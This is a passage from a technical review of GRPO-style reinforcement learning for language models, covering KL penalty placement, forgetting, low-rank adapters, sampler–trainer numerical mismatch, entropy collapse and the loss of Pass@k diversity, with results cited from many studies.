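Most of these comparisons use mathematics scores from the end of a run. They show that a model can learn mathematics without the penalty. But the argument for the penalty is mainly about abilities that the reward doesn't measure, so a negligible difference on five mathematics benchmarks doesn't test its main claim.

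### A penalty can be on without restraining the policy

Software can apply the KL estimate in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward before calculating the advantages, or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues worked out the gradient for each combination and then trained models with all four:

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training |
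|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct for the reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (usual in GRPO) | That of the forward KL, token by token | Stable |

When K1 is used in the loss, it estimates the KL divergence accurately, but its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy back towards the reference model. A team could set β above zero, log a sensible KL value and still have no restraint on drift.

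GRPO's usual form was stable but not the best. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with β at 0.05, scores with K1 in the reward were higher than with the usual form by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. The larger gain outside mathematics would be expected if a correct penalty preserves more of the model's other abilities. But the pattern was reversed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the gain was 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences.

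According to *ARMOR* (2026), which studies runs at the point where they start to over-optimise, even a correct reverse KL penalty penalises answers that the reference model would rarely give but hardly penalises the policy for abandoning answers that the reference model gives often. Suppose the reference model uses four solution methods equally often. If the policy uses only one of them, the reverse KL divergence is log 4, or 1.39 for the whole answer, and can't go any higher. The forward KL divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of using the other three approaches zero. If the remaining method is a shortcut that works only on the training problems, the penalty will do little to stop the policy from relying on it.

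That argument applies less directly to the usual form of GRPO's KL penalty, because its gradient follows the forward KL divergence at each token. The penalty does counteract the loss of tokens that the reference model favours, but only at points in an answer that the policy still reaches. If the policy no longer starts a particular solution method, the penalty can't preserve that method's later steps.

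### Does distance predict forgetting?

If drift lowers held-out accuracy, models that have drifted further should lose more of it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by training dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some copies by GRPO with no KL penalty and others by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. They then tested every copy on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including ones for general knowledge, programming and following instructions.

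GRPO improved the models at the new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more on the old benchmarks. The forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues got a cleaner result with a small image-recognition network, which they trained first on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then only to tell odd digits from even ones. Forward and reverse KL, which measure how much the network's outputs had changed, explained 96% and 93% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. Measures of how far its weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

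Shenfeld and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to training on the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the ratio of A to B gives 75% A and 25% B, at a KL divergence of log 2.5 (0.92) from the original model. Fine-tuning on a textbook that contains only B also gives a model that is always right, but at a KL divergence of log 10 (2.30). They prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples ends at the always-correct policy closest to the original in KL divergence.

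They checked this by giving the small network labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as low as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the final model's KL divergence rather than on the training algorithm.

This result supports both sides of the KL dispute, because distance seems to matter but GRPO keeps it fairly small without a KL penalty. The evidence is weaker for comparing GRPO checkpoints with each other, because the fit pools GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, and much of the spread in KL comes from the difference between the two methods.

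Later work found a looser connection between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which would explain about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. Some of its models had a higher KL divergence but forgot less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took models that had learned safe behaviour through GRPO and fine-tuned them on GSM8K with many settings. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently once the divergence reached about 0.3 per token. Larger models lost less at the same KL divergence.

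Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, challenge the idea that GRPO protects old abilities. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, its accuracy on the five tasks averaged 59.3% when measured right after training on each one, but 48.5% after training on all five. Its average on eleven outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. Among these, accuracy on questions about real-world scenes fell from 68.2% to 47.6%, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 56.9% to 65.1%.

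Luo and colleagues blame the data on which GRPO measures KL. The software calculates the penalty on the current task's problems, but forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour has changed on the *old* tasks. They prove a bound for the latter:

$$|\eta_{\text{old}}-\eta_{\text{new}}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The left side is the change in average reward on an old task, B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D̄ is the average KL divergence per token on answers that the old model writes to old problems. With rewards of 0 or 1, answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, average reward on the old task can fall by at most 22 percentage points. At 0.002 per token, the bound reaches 100 points, the largest loss possible. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which distance matters than for predicting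 a loss.

The experiments mostly support this account. Adding GRPO's ordinary KL penalty slightly lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new tasks, to 58.7%, and raised its final average to 52.2%. Across three model sizes, however, the penalty always reduced learning on new tasks and didn't reliably improve the final score.

All these studies measure forgetting on tasks unlike the ones in training. They are good evidence that drift can lower the score on a separate benchmark while the training reward rises, but they don't show that it lowers accuracy on new problems from the training source. In *RL's Razor*, that accuracy went up. The forgetting that Zeng and colleagues recorded on AIME is an intermediate case, because those problems resemble the training set but come from a different source.

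### Low-rank adapters as a limit on drift

Another way to limit drift is to restrict which changes the weights can make. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

B and A are narrow matrices, and their shared inner dimension r is the rank. For a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, ordinary training adjusts 4 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter adjusts 64,000.

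Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K at six adapter ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence from the starting model grew with the rank, and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. They also derived an upper bound on the divergence that grows with the rank, but the bound is for a single-layer classifier, so it only roughly explains what happens in a language model.

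Accuracy barely changed with the rank. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a KL penalty, GSM8K scores stayed between 75.6% and 77.6%. A tenfold increase in KL divergence therefore did not visibly lower accuracy here, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of damage.

They also compared a rank-16 adapter with training all the weights in Gemma-3-1B. The adapter kept the KL divergence at least ten times lower, while the KL penalty reduced it only modestly with both methods. When all the weights were trained, the reward fell to zero without the penalty and ended at 3.0 with it, on a scale that combined correctness and format. The adapter's reward ended just below 4.0 with or without the penalty.

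The learning rate may have contributed to the collapse of the fully trained model without a penalty. Both methods used the same rate, five times the one in *DAPO*, and adapters can usually be trained at a higher rate than full models. Rottman and colleagues used one seed and 300 steps, and they present the results as preliminary.

### When sampling and training use different numerical code

The second kind of distance would be zero if the model that sampled the answers were identical to the one being trained. But most teams generate rollouts with a fast inference program such as vLLM and compute updates with separate training software. Both programs load the same weights but round their arithmetic differently.

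Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The two programs add billions of numbers in different orders, sometimes at different precision, and the order can depend on how many answers they process at once.

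The effect is tiny for most tokens but large for a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampling program's most likely next word was "that", while the training program gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. In a run with a smaller model, the largest difference in log-probability within a batch could approach 1, which means the two probabilities differed by a factor of nearly 2.7.

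Such differences make the updates off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers drawn from a different distribution than its own. In on-policy training, an advantage shared by every possible token cancels out on average, so only differences in reward matter. Suppose the sampling program draws a token 12% of the time while the training program gives it a probability of 10%. Suppose also that every token at that point has the same advantage, so there is no reason to change this one's probability. If the shared advantage is positive, the token is still reinforced too often, and its probability rises towards 12%. If the shared advantage is negative, its probability falls below 10%.

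A common remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by its training probability divided by its sampling probability. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it. The sampling program may still reach some half-finished answers more often than the trained model would.

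Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of the gap by adding a third calculation, in which the training program scores the tokens with the sampler's weights:

$$\delta_t=\underbrace{\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{old}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\pi_{\text{old}}-\log\pi_{\text{samp}}}_{\text{numerical difference}}$$

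The policy lag comes from the sampler's out-of-date weights, and the numerical difference comes from its arithmetic. In their runs, the numerical difference stayed about the same size, but the lag could keep growing, because a biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased.

In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B trained on Countdown for 40 steps. Its accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% when the sampler matched the model being trained. Without correction, accuracy reached only 26.4% with a sampler that used low-precision numbers, and fell to 0.2% with one that kept its original weights throughout. Importance sampling raised these two results to 43.2% and 20.9%, so it recovered most of the accuracy lost to low precision but less than half of that lost to outdated weights.

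*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, rather than being constant noise, and that smaller updates suppress it. This may be compatible with the finding of constant noise, since 40 steps are too few to show a slow increase.

### Why mismatch usually ends in collapse

If a mismatch damages the model, the sampling program will soon generate answers with the damaged weights, and the training reward will fall along with the test score, which is called a collapse.

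*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the effect of numerical differences between sampling and training by using a sampling program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. The main comparison trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO that takes one update per batch. With ordinary vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With exact sampling, the reward and the AIME score kept improving, to 0.753 and 0.534. Only the sampling program differed, so this is strong evidence that small numerical differences can ruin a run by themselves.

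GRPO also failed with a 1.7-billion-parameter model when vLLM generated the samples and the training program recalculated the old probabilities for GRPO's ratio. The training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to near zero after step 1,665. With exact sampling, it stayed around 0.93. During the first decline, the KL estimates for the updates stayed close to those of the exact-sampling run. They compared the current policy with the recalculated probabilities, so they did not measure the mismatch with the sampler.

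Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw the same kind of failure at ByteDance, where four GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter tool-using model collapsed after a period of stable learning. Some of those runs took only one update per batch, so reusing old rollouts wasn't the cause.

The exception is a sampler that hasn't yet received the damaged weights. In Li and colleagues' run with the original weights, the sampler never changed, so the average reward of its answers couldn't reflect the harm. Meanwhile, the trained model's test accuracy fell from 8.2% to 0.2%. This held-out regression would show up as a collapse in reward as soon as the sampler loaded the new weights. Few teams let a sampler fall that far behind, but a shorter delay can also hide the start of a decline.

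Mismatch can also limit a model's improvement even when it doesn't lower accuracy. Khatri and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic in both programs for the final layer, which computes token probabilities. The fitted ceiling on held-out accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than their 0.02 margin of error.

Another fix is to change the number format. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites work that traces much of the mismatch to BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range of values but low precision. Switching both programs to FP16, which has a narrower range but higher precision, substantially reduced the mismatch.

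### Extreme tokens after tool calls

The policy's average distance from the reference model can look normal even when the probabilities of a few tokens have changed a lot. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this in agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A tool's output can create a context that the policy's own writing would rarely have produced, and in which the reference model gives a low probability to what the policy writes next.

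Microsoft tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. During training, this value grew steadily in text that followed tool calls but stayed level or fell in ordinary text. The average loss, reward and entropy looked stable while it grew.

The average can hide this. Suppose one token in 20 follows a tool call, and a tenth of those tokens have a log-ratio of 3, meaning that their probability has changed by a factor of about 20. All other tokens have a log-ratio of 0.01. The average over all tokens is then 0.025 and the 95th percentile is 0.01, but the 95th percentile among tokens that follow a tool call is 3.

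This is distance from the reference model, so it doesn't by itself show a mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Microsoft argues that large ratios make the updates erratic, but that follows directly only if the objective weights tokens by their ratio to the reference model, and GRPO's main term uses the ratio to the model that generated the batch. The evidence comes from a small reproduction of a problem first seen in production. It shows that the ratios grew but doesn't show that held-out accuracy fell. In the same experiments, restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

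## Why does the model lose variety, and does that harm generalisation?

In the *RLoop* experiments, GRPO raised single-try accuracy on all four benchmarks but lowered Pass@32 on three of them. The usual explanation is that training concentrates probability on fewer ways of answering. Researchers mostly track this by measuring entropy, which falls in most GRPO runs unless something counteracts the decline.

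Lost variety could also lower single-try accuracy on held-out problems. Suppose a model uses method A 75% of the time and method B 25% of the time, and both work equally well on the training problems. Training could shift the split to 95:5 without changing the reward. If only method B works on some held-out problems, accuracy on those would drop from 25% to 5%. But a fall in entropy doesn't show this has happened, because entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes.

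### Why entropy falls

At each position, a language model computes a score called a logit, z, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how the entropy H at one position responds to small changes in the logits:

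$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens that are already likely get the larger logit increases, and entropy then falls, whereas it rises if unlikely tokens gain more. Suppose the model writes "so" with probability 0.8 and "but" with probability 0.2, and an update raises the logit of "so" by 0.025 and lowers that of "but" by 0.1. The covariance is 0.028, and entropy falls by almost exactly that much, from 0.50 to about 0.47. Reversing the signs of both changes raises entropy by nearly the same amount.

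A trained model's likely tokens are usually its better ones, so they tend to have higher advantages and the covariance tends to be positive. Sampling adds a further push. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average change in a logit is

$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the advantage. The probability π(a) appears because the model can only learn from what it samples. Take the earlier example of a model that gives correct answer A 30% of the time and correct answer B 10% of the time. Both correct answers have an advantage of +1.22, but A appears three times as often, so its logit rises three times as much. With η at 1, one update moves the ratio of A to B from 3:1 to about 3.8:1, although the reward never favoured A over B. The idealised calculation in *RL's Razor* kept that ratio fixed, but this update doesn't.

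Cui and colleagues tested the covariance result by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. At the start, the covariance was large and entropy fell quickly. As the fall slowed, the covariance settled at a lower but still positive level. The covariance was higher on problems the model already solved often.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found almost no step-by-step correlation between covariance and the fall in entropy (between −0.04 and −0.08 in ordinary GRPO runs). But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) used covariance to correctly predict whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases.

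The two teams tested different versions of the result. Yu and colleagues used the actual logit changes, so they were checking an approximation that has to hold for small changes. Jin and colleagues used advantages in their place, which assumes a simple optimiser. Real training uses AdamW, which rescales every update according to past gradients. The general account of how a distribution sharpens is therefore sound, but advantages alone poorly predict how entropy will change at the next step.

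Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using only the rollouts with positive advantages, and separately using only those with negative advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the positive-only run and 0.88 in the negative-only run. Ordinary GRPO, which uses both, ended close to the positive-only run, at 0.018. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of the others. Because likely tokens are sampled most, this tends to concentrate probability on them. A negative advantage has the opposite effect.

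### How clipping holds back unlikely tokens

GRPO's clip usually has the same limit in both directions. In a good answer, the upper limit in practice restricts only unlikely tokens, whose rise in probability would have increased entropy. The lower limit helps preserve entropy because it stops the probability of a rare token in a bad answer from falling further.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms both effects on mathematics problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower limit reduced it.

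Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the upper clipping limit matters more than the lower one when the two are equal. With four updates per batch, entropy ended at 0.018 with both limits at 0.2 and at 0.067 with no clipping. Raising only the upper limit to 0.28 (Clip-Higher) left entropy at 0.54. The difference between 0.2 and 0.28 compounds over batches. After ten batches at the upper limit, a token with an initial probability of 0.01 reaches 0.118 when the limit is 0.28, compared with 0.062 when it is 0.2.

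But clipping can't be the only cause. Entropy in Jin and colleagues' run still fell from about 0.37 to 0.12 with one update per batch, a setting in which clipping has no effect.

### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in validation accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. A simple curve described how the two were related:

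$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

R is validation accuracy, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With invented values of 0.2 for a and 0.6 for b, accuracy would be 20% at an entropy of 0.7 and 38% at 0.1. Its maximum would be 40%, at zero entropy. On this view, a model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The same curve fitted GRPO and two other algorithms.

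If the formula is right, it can explain a plateau but not a held-out regression, because accuracy in the formula only rises as entropy falls. The close fit also doesn't show that entropy limits accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues doubt that the formula is universal, since teams using other models or older rollouts have seen different patterns.

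### What happens when entropy is held up?

A better test is to change the entropy and see whether accuracy changes too. The Skywork team, whose KL penalty experiments appear above, argued in the same 2025 report that preventing early entropy collapse is critical for test performance. They used an entropy bonus, but a fixed coefficient was hard to choose because a large one made entropy climb rapidly and a small one had no effect. They therefore raised the coefficient whenever entropy fell below a target and lowered it otherwise.

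Cui and colleagues instead limited updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to those tokens, while Clip-Cov removes the gradient from some of them. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software verl, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 across benchmarks with KL-Cov, compared with 45.8 with ordinary GRPO. Its AIME 2024 score was 36.8, compared with 21.8. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2.0 points on average. These results support the idea that low entropy limits learning, although both methods also change which tokens the model learns from.

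Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's 17,000 problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers per problem. They chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on AIME 2025, one of the five benchmarks. The table gives average scores in percent. Unless marked otherwise, all runs below the second row used four updates per batch.

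| Training | Final entropy | Single try | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper clip limit raised | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
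| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

The adaptive bonus used Skywork's method, with the target set to the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that target while accuracy kept improving, so a model can learn without losing much entropy. The final entropy was 17 times that of ordinary GRPO, but single-try accuracy was about the same.

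More updates per batch also produced higher training rewards. Single-try accuracy rose by less than one point, while Pass@64 fell by about three points. Jin and colleagues suggest that this may be overfitting. On MATH-500, Minerva and AMC, four updates per batch left Pass@64 lower than in the untrained model.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov didn't improve single-try accuracy in these experiments, averaging 45.0 and 43.5. Removing the gradient from randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages gave 44.9, so choosing tokens by covariance made no visible difference to that score. Clip-Cov had the highest Pass@64, though, at 75.8. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

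The link between entropy and accuracy also depended on the task. Across the trained Qwen models, entropy's correlation with single-try accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. It was close to zero on most of the mathematics benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83, opposite in sign to the Qwen result, though this comes from only six trained versions.

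Low entropy did make the model's confidence a less useful sign of whether it was right. Before training, the Qwen model usually gave its correct answers a higher probability than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, and the effect was stronger in runs that lost more entropy.

Verma reports similarly mixed results in practice. Low entropy was "productive sharpening" in some runs, while a run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy but its accuracy zigzagged.

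### What average entropy leaves out

Yu and colleagues offer one reason why the evidence is so mixed. Average token entropy combines the entropy of successful and failed answers:

$$H_{\text{tok}}=p_+H_++p_-H_-$$

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of successful and failed answers to a problem, and H₊ and H₋ are their average token entropies. Suppose successful answers have an entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.4. If the success rate rises from 25% to 75%, average entropy falls from 0.35 to 0.25, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied.

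Failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models compared. The difference remained between successful and failed answers to the same problems, although for two models it could have been chance. Some of the entropy that GRPO removes is therefore probably uncertainty associated with mistakes.

Successful answers can also vary without using different methods, for example by phrasing the same algebra in several ways. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues grouped correct answers with sound reasoning by solution strategy, and calculated an effective number of strategies:

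$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_z q_z\log q_z\Big)$$

where q_z is the share of these answers that use strategy z. Four equally common strategies give an N_eff of 4. If one strategy grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, N_eff drops to about 2.6, even though all four still occur.

One study trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and five variants, for one pass through 8,000 problems. Every method reduced the effective number of strategies, leaving between 84% and almost 100% of the starting number. Models that kept more strategies generally had higher Pass@64 on MATH-500. The correlation was 0.81 across six 3-billion-parameter models and 1.00 across five 7-billion-parameter models, but both groups are small and each model had only one training seed.

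One GRPO variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training. This hardly affected the accuracy of single answers but left more problems that the model couldn't solve in 64 attempts. With greedy decoding, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO answered 71.0% of MATH-500 problems correctly, against 71.8% for ordinary GRPO and 36.0% for the starting model. Its Pass@64 was 89.6%, against 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% for the starting model.

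### Variety lost before GRPO begins

Many teams first fine-tune a model on worked solutions, then start GRPO from the checkpoint with the highest Pass@1. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, ICML 2026 workshop) shows how this can go wrong. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes, then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps with DAPO's version of GRPO, using a group size of eight. They tested the models on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, and averaged the results over three seeds.

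| Fine-tuning passes | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak Pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The checkpoint with the highest Pass@1 before GRPO did worst afterwards. In one seed of the 5.8-pass model, Pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200. Aphale and Liu explain the failure through groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. With success rate p and g rollouts per group, the probability of such a group is

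$$P(\text{identical rewards})=(1-p)^g+p^g$$

In a group of eight, the chance that every answer fails exceeds one half once the success rate p falls below 0.083. At p = 0.020 it is 85%, so most groups contribute nothing to the update. This explains why the model couldn't recover, but not why its success rate fell in the first place. If success on the training problems also fell, as the proposed explanation requires, the run was a collapse rather than a held-out regression.

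The evidence that low entropy was responsible is weaker than the table suggests. Peak Pass@10 had a correlation of +0.69 with entropy before GRPO, but it also had a correlation of −0.75 with Pass@1, and both entropy and Pass@1 change with the amount of fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu also measured entropy only at the first token of the answer. When they raised the 5.8-pass model's entropy with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token, its peak Pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.214 in the one seed they tried. Random variety evidently doesn't replace variety among plausible solutions.

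The size of the effect also depends on the test. With 128 answers per problem instead of 20, Pass@10 after GRPO was 0.597 for the model with one pass of fine-tuning and 0.553 for the model with 5.8 passes, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 33 in the peak scores. The model with 1.9 passes did best, at 0.643.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B didn't fail this way. Its peak Pass@10 stayed between 0.861 and 0.891 at all four depths, even though fine-tuning more than halved its entropy, from 0.399 to 0.185. Its Pass@1 before GRPO was at least 0.351, so few groups had identical rewards. A low success rate may therefore matter as much as low entropy.

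### How Pass@k can fall while Pass@1 holds

For a problem with success rate p, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so when k is large, average Pass@k depends mostly on the problems the model rarely solves. Suppose training lowers the success rate on a hard problem from 2% to 0.2%. Pass@1 falls by only 1.8 percentage points, but Pass@256 falls from 99% to 40%. If the success rate on an easier problem also rises from 50% to 51.8%, average Pass@1 across the two doesn't change. The easier problem's Pass@256 was already almost 100%, so it can't offset the hard problem's fall.

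This loss can also slow later training. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct answer about 15% of the time. At 0.2%, that drops to 1.6%, so GRPO rarely has a correct answer to reinforce. A model that stops producing its rare correct solutions to hard training problems may then plateau, even if its single-try accuracy hasn't yet fallen.

A model can reach a high Pass@k without being able to reason its way to a solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a Pass@256 of about 23%. Some of the decline in Pass@k after GRPO could come from fewer lucky guesses. Yu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting only strategies with sound reasoning, although they rely on another model to judge soundness.

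### Twenty passes through MATH

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked both measures through a long training run in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from the MATH training set for 20 passes, or 140 steps. They sampled eight rollouts per problem and used no KL penalty.

Training success and single-try accuracy on MATH-500 rose together for the first five passes. Over the next 15, training success climbed from 68.7% to 77.1%, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed at around 72%. Because MATH-500 comes from the same source as the training problems, this plateau is better evidence of overfitting than one on AIME would be, but it is not a regression.

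Pass@256 did fall. The table gives the average of two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

| | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The starting model's average Pass@256 was 79.7%, so roughly half of the total decline came before the fifth pass. The later fall of 4.6 points is about two standard errors if we treat the two tests as independent. Comparing the starting and final models problem by problem gives a clearer result. Across these two benchmarks and AIME 2025, the final model solved 38 problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed 152 that the starting model had solved. The net loss of 114 problems is more than eight standard errors by the paired method above.

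The run probably used REINFORCE, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each rollout with the rest of its group. Chen and colleagues describe the method only as "standard RLVR", but the run's final Pass@256 of 70.6% matches the average of their REINFORCE model's scores on the two benchmarks, 68.7% and 72.4%. Their GRPO model showed a similar pattern. On MATH-500, its Pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5% while its Pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. On AIME 2025, its Pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. They trained one model with each method.

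Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Near the end of the run, 64.3% of the training problems had at least seven correct rollouts out of eight, up from 16.0% at the start. More training on these problems can make the solutions the model already produces most often even more likely, but it can hardly raise Pass@256, because even a problem with a true success rate of one in eight has a Pass@256 of almost exactly 100%.

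That last condition matters because eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a problem's success rate. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% will occasionally produce a correct rollout, and training on it could still raise its Pass@256 a lot. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating, which accounts for this uncertainty and concentrates training on problems with few or no correct rollouts.

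### Does a falling Pass@k rule out new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with RLVR solve more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but fewer when given many. They concluded that current RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and doesn't extend what it can solve.

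Chen and colleagues object that the total Pass@256 combines gains and losses. If a model learned to solve ten new problems but could no longer solve twenty old ones, its Pass@256 would fall. In their long run, the starting model failed 265 held-out problems in all 256 attempts. The model solved 70 of these at least once after two passes of training, and 38 after 20 passes.

Many of those gains could be luck, like some of the turnover in *RLoop*, because a model can solve a problem with a low success rate in one test and miss it in another. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how likely it was that all c correct answers would fall in the later of two equal sets of attempts if nothing had changed:

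$$P(c)=\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

The probability is 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five. Only three of the 38 problems gained by the end had five or more correct answers, while the starting model had answered 32 of the 152 lost problems correctly at least five times. The evidence for lost solutions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for new ones.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model only on problems for which all eight rollouts were wrong. Ordinary GRPO can't learn from these problems because it gives every rollout an advantage of zero, so their method penalised the wrong answers, which moves probability towards other answers. The model's Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it. This supports their claim that the choice of training problems affects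 the decline. The rise in Pass@256 could come from more varied attempts as well as from new reasoning.

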